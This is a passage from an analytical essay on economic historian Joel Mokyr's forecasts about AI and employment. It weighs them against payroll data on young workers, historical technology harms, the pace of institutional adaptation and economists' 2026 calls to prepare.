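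The clearest sign of harm is among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent after November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, while employment in the other three grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

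This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. In their main regression, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they compared occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the relative decline shrank to 9 points and was only marginally significant. Employment in the two groups of occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

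Other researchers have found smaller effects. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) also linked AI exposure to falling employment only among younger workers, and judged the effect on overall unemployment to be slight. A study described by Noahpinion found that American firms that adopt more AI tend to hire people, including beginners. That is encouraging, but it may be because thriving firms both adopt more AI and hire more people.

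In an August interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that by 2030 AI would be much more capable and productivity would be growing faster, but unemployment would be "somewhere in its historical range". He worries that companies which stop hiring beginners will later lack experienced staff. That is also a problem for Mokyr's advice about flexible training, because people learn much of a new occupation on the job, after someone has hired them.

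These figures are good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment in America by late 2026. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of systems that can do most of what experienced workers do, because low unemployment today is compatible with both Mokyr's view and DeLong's. For much of the nineteenth century, railways increased the demand for horses, since people still needed them to cart goods to and from the stations. The number of horses in 1900 would not have helped anyone predict the collapse that followed once trucks could do the carting. The nearest equivalent to those horses today is experienced workers in occupations where AI assists people. A sustained fall in their pay or hiring would be a much more serious warning than the gap among 22-year-olds.

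## How much can a historian say in advance about AI?

Mokyr is usually wary of forecasting from the past. When Aventine asked him how AI compares with earlier world-changing technologies, he said it would be "rash and irresponsible" to say how AI will change things. He compared the question to asking Thomas Newcomen how his steam engine would change the world. Newcomen built the engine to pump water out of mines, and he died in 1729, 75 years before a steam locomotive first ran on rails.

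Yet in the same conversation Mokyr forecast that AI would not create abundance and that this time would not be different for jobs.

### Why he avoids forecasts

In the Stockholm interview, published as *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr*, Mokyr recalled buying his first IBM PC in the early 1980s. He found it a convenient word processor but never imagined that he would use it to play music, watch movies or talk to his cousins. He thinks people usually take a while to see how radical an invention is.

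He added that the effects depend less on the invention than on the people who use it, so he wants to know who will control AI and who will regulate it. Nobody can learn that by studying the technology. Mokyr also thinks history could often have gone another way, and said on Freakonomics Radio that many things that could have happened never did.

Mokyr gave an example from the Middle Ages on Conversations with Tyler. The Catholic Church banned marriage between even distant cousins, partly because it thought incest a grave sin and partly, he believes, to weaken powerful families and inherit from people who died without heirs. As extended families weakened, Europeans formed guilds, universities and self-governing cities with people they were not related to. Mokyr considers these organizations a main reason why Europe and China developed so differently, and he is sure the Church foresaw none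 of this.

In Social Science Bites' *Joel Mokyr on Economic Lessons from the Past* (January 2022), Mokyr said he warns his students that any sentence beginning "History teaches us" is probably wrong, because the present differs too much from the past for easy lessons.

If nobody can tell what AI will do, there is as much reason to doubt predictions that unemployment will stay near 4 percent as predictions that it will reach 20 percent.

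### Harms that nobody expected

New technologies have also done damage that surprised people. Mokyr gave Aventine the examples of fossil fuels, leaded gasoline, asbestos and CFCs, the gases once used in spray cans. He had discussed them at more length in *Is Technology Our Enemy?* (2025), a commentary for Bocconi University in Milan. He wrote it in 2023, and the university republished it on the day he won the prize.

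The commentary borrows the term "bite-back" from the historian Edward Tenner for the unintended effects of an innovation. Mokyr's explanation of these effects follows from his theory of growth. Many inventions work before anyone understands why, and people who don't know why something works can't easily tell what else it will do. His most striking example is the process for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which dates from just before the First World War. By 2000, about half the nutrients in the world's crops depended on it. Long after its invention, scientists realized that nitrates from fertilizer were causing huge blooms of algae and leaving dead zones in coastal waters.

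A technology's harms can take decades to show. Chemists developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928 and first linked them to ozone loss in 1974. So we can infer little about a technology's long-run effects from a few good years.

Mokyr writes that experts can at least estimate how likely various outcomes of climate change are, but he thinks nobody has the scientific basis to do the same for AI. He finds it hard to see how AI could threaten human existence as nuclear weapons do. But he worries about an endless contest in which autocrats and criminals who use AI keep getting around each new safeguard. He writes that if AI destroyed people's trust in institutions and sources of information, it might also destroy democratic civil society.

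Unlike with CFCs, people saw the danger of leaded gasoline early. Five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and scientists warned publicly that the exhaust could harm everyone else. Americans failed to act on the warnings and kept driving on leaded gasoline for decades. Mass job losses from AI would be more like lead than like CFCs, since economists and AI executives have been warning about them for years.

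Mokyr's usual remedy is more technology, such as a safer additive or a substitute for CFCs. He admits that such fixes are not automatic. A company that causes harm has little reason to pay for a solution until regulators or courts force it to, and taxpayers and consumers often bear the cost. Still, he thinks technological solutions are more likely than political ones.

That ranking is not much comfort about jobs. A chemist can replace lead in gasoline, but no invention automatically replaces the wages of an accountant whose employer no longer needs her. She might find new work, as Mokyr expects most people will. If she doesn't, she will need retraining or income support, which politicians have to provide.

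### The predictions he makes anyway

Two days after the prize, Mokyr told Marketplace that he did not think "any of the pessimistic predictions about AI" would come true. He probably meant something narrower than the literal claim, which would cover lost jobs, fraud, surveillance and even his own fear for democratic civil society. He had just rejected the idea that AI would replace the human race, and he went on to say that he wished he could be as hopeful about institutions and politics.

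On that reading, Mokyr trusts the technology but worries about the people in charge of it. Unemployment depends on both, so confidence in the technology isn't enough to rule out mass job losses. Software determines which tasks a company can automate, while taxes, labor law and schools influence how many people lose their jobs and how soon they find others.

In July 2026, Russian media reported a bolder prediction from Mokyr. According to the headline of Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Нобелевский лауреат Мокир* (2026), technologies that make people younger will contribute more to the economy than AI. The article adds the condition that the treatments extend human life by at least half, which would raise American life expectancy from about 79 years to nearly 120. Arkhangelsk-INFO's *Будущее технологий омоложения* credits the remark to the state news agency RIA Novosti. Neither article gives his original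 words or says on what occasion he made the remark, so the prediction deserves less weight than his recorded interviews.

If the report is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the Bocconi commentary. Ranking two technologies by their effect on the economy requires some idea of how large each effect will be, and Mokyr had written that no such estimate exists for AI. The condition makes the two slightly easier to reconcile, because adding forty healthy years to most lives would be enormous by any standard. Those extra years would also weaken his case for labor scarcity if people spent many of them working.

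On a charitable reading, Mokyr's caution is compatible with his predictions because history may support broad patterns even when it cannot support particular outcomes. In 1712 a thoughtful observer could have guessed that people would find other uses for steam without being able to name the railway. Mokyr likewise predicts a broad pattern when he says the jobs of 2100 will include some we cannot imagine, without naming an occupation or giving a number.

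Mokyr's prediction that AI won't cause mass unemployment rules out a definite range of outcomes. It would be wrong if AI left 15 percent of the workforce jobless for a decade, even if new occupations appeared in the meantime. To make this prediction, Mokyr needs to know roughly how many tasks machines will take over, how fast, and how many new tasks people will still do better or more cheaply. He says nobody can foresee these details.

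In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr was more careful. Discussing whether innovation will continue, he wrote on one slide, "Can I be sure? No," and he was optimistic only "if the patterns of the past hold up". He did give reasons to think it will continue. In his view, the conditions that produced inventions in the past are even stronger now, because scientists have better instruments than ever and successful ones can win tenure, prizes and fame on a scale that hardly existed before 1900.

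Mokyr has no equally good argument about jobs. A past pattern is a good guide only while its causes persist. Work survived mainly because machines could do so little, as the 2015 paper argued, and AI companies are trying to remove that limit.

The published text of the lecture goes further on growth. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) quotes its conclusion that growth is "in fact inevitable if humankind is to cope" with the threats it faces. This describes what humanity needs rather than predicting what it will get. A few lines later, Mokyr expects science to be able to supply the necessary knowledge but sees "no guarantee" that institutions will recognize the danger in time.

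### When technology outruns institutions

Mokyr makes one large exception to his optimism, for very rapid change. He told Marketplace that major technological changes in the past were relatively slow, so labor relations and the organization of work had time to adjust, and "it all worked out reasonably well". If change is very quick, he thinks institutions will fall behind, societies could be in trouble, and unexpected things could happen.

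In the lecture, he compared this to evolution. A species can adapt to a changing environment if the change is slow enough, because each generation can differ only a little from the last. A sudden shock can wipe it out. Mokyr said that institutions have usually adapted, but slowly. He is therefore concerned that technological change has accelerated in recent decades, and even more concerned that the acceleration is increasing.

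The effect on jobs depends heavily on how fast the change comes. Suppose that people in some occupation work for 40 years, that their ages are evenly spread, and that employers come to need only half as many of them. One-fortieth of the original workforce retires each year. If the decline takes twenty years, employers can stop hiring and avoid dismissing anyone. If it takes five, only an eighth of the workforce retires, and another three-eighths must find different work, many of them in mid-career. The fast decline is a little less harsh than this because some of them would have left by choice. Even the slow decline is hard on young people, who have to start in another occupation.

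Britain's institutions responded late to industrialization, even though they had decades to adapt. Cotton mills spread from the 1770s, but the first government factory inspectors started work only after an act of 1833, and Parliament did not introduce unemployment insurance until 1911. Mokyr said on Conversations with Tyler that British living standards in 1840 were probably not much better than in 1760. He said the Industrial Revolution was less obviously good for the people who lived through it, but "very good for their grandchildren".

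This exception weakens his own inference about jobs. Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to spread, and none of them caused lasting mass unemployment. If their slowness is part of the reason, as Mokyr believes, then the historical record shows that societies can absorb slow transitions but contains hardly any evidence about fast ones. His forecast for jobs therefore depends on how fast AI will spread through the economy, which he has not forecast.

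He could reply that inventions usually spread more slowly than they improve. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1920 electric motors still supplied only about half the power in American factories, because owners had to redesign their buildings to get the full benefit. Companies also need time to reorganize around AI, and many will want a person to take responsibility for its mistakes. But AI runs on computers and networks that offices already have, so at least one cause of delay is much weaker this time.

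### His fears for democracy

"I'm not sure democracy will survive, but I'm sure technological advances will," Mokyr told the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, in an interview quoted in *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2025), a post on the economist Alvin Roth's blog Market Designer. He pointed out that Newton, Galileo and Spinoza all lived in undemocratic societies, and that China now builds electric cars and solar panels in enormous numbers. When asked whether he would want his daughters to live in an advanced but undemocratic world, he said no, but that he wasn't sure he could prevent it.

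His certainty about technology is surprising, given that his lecture described autocracies as hostile to free research. One explanation is that inventors can move, so one government's bad policy need not stop progress everywhere as long as countries compete. He told Aventine that cuts to American science would move leading research to China and perhaps Europe, and would slow progress only slightly.

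Displaced workers cannot move so easily, and the fate of democracy matters a good deal to them. The 2015 paper relied on governments to help people through a painful transition. Voters can demand that help, but a government that needs neither their votes nor much of their labor has less reason to give it. So even if Mokyr is right about the technology, the institutional failure he fears could turn a difficult transition into lasting hardship.

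Mokyr still holds this view. In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI* reported that he worries more about the social and political institutions around AI than about AI itself. He is especially concerned about tolerance for heretical ideas, competition that keeps dominant firms in check, and the public bodies that decide which claims are established.

### Two other ways to handle the uncertainty

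Many economists are just as unsure as Mokyr about what AI will do, but conclude that governments should prepare for the worst cases now. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a short statement. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), it had almost 2,000 signatures within two days, from people as far apart politically as Krugman and Cowen. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), names Brynjolfsson and Korinek among the statement's four organizers. It quotes only two of the laureates, Acemoglu and Michael Spence, and does not indicate whether Mokyr signed.

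According to the statement, AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks include "large-scale job displacement", and the opportunities include big gains in living standards. Fortune (2026) took the statement as an admission that the profession is "flying blind".

Korinek starts from the same history as Mokyr. He said in the announcement that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, but that AI may give them only a few years, and "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". People can prepare for an outcome without predicting it, so signing the statement did not commit anyone to a forecast of mass unemployment, and a month later Brynjolfsson predicted a normal unemployment rate for 2030.

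The statement is weak because it is so general. Its "may" and "could" are compatible with almost any outcome, and Krugman and Cowen would probably disagree about which institutions to build. Preparation can also have drawbacks. Mokyr wants AI to advance quickly, so he would object to safeguards that slowed it much, but he could still support better unemployment insurance, which would not slow it at all.

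Anthropic took a more numerical approach in its 2026 economic scenarios. In the most extreme one, unemployment is 12 percent. The American rate peaked at 10 percent in 2009, after the financial crisis, and at nearly 15 percent in April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. The 2020 rate fell within months as businesses reopened. A 12 percent rate that lasted for years would be far more damaging, though well below the 20 percent that Amodei had described as possible.

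A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, and an extreme one is only the worst case someone chose to work out. But it includes a number that people can later compare with what happened. Mokyr has in effect described two scenarios himself, a slow change that institutions can absorb and a fast one that they cannot. He has not said how fast is too fast, or how much unemployment would count against his view. If the American unemployment rate were 8 percent in 2032, he and his critics could both claim to have been right.
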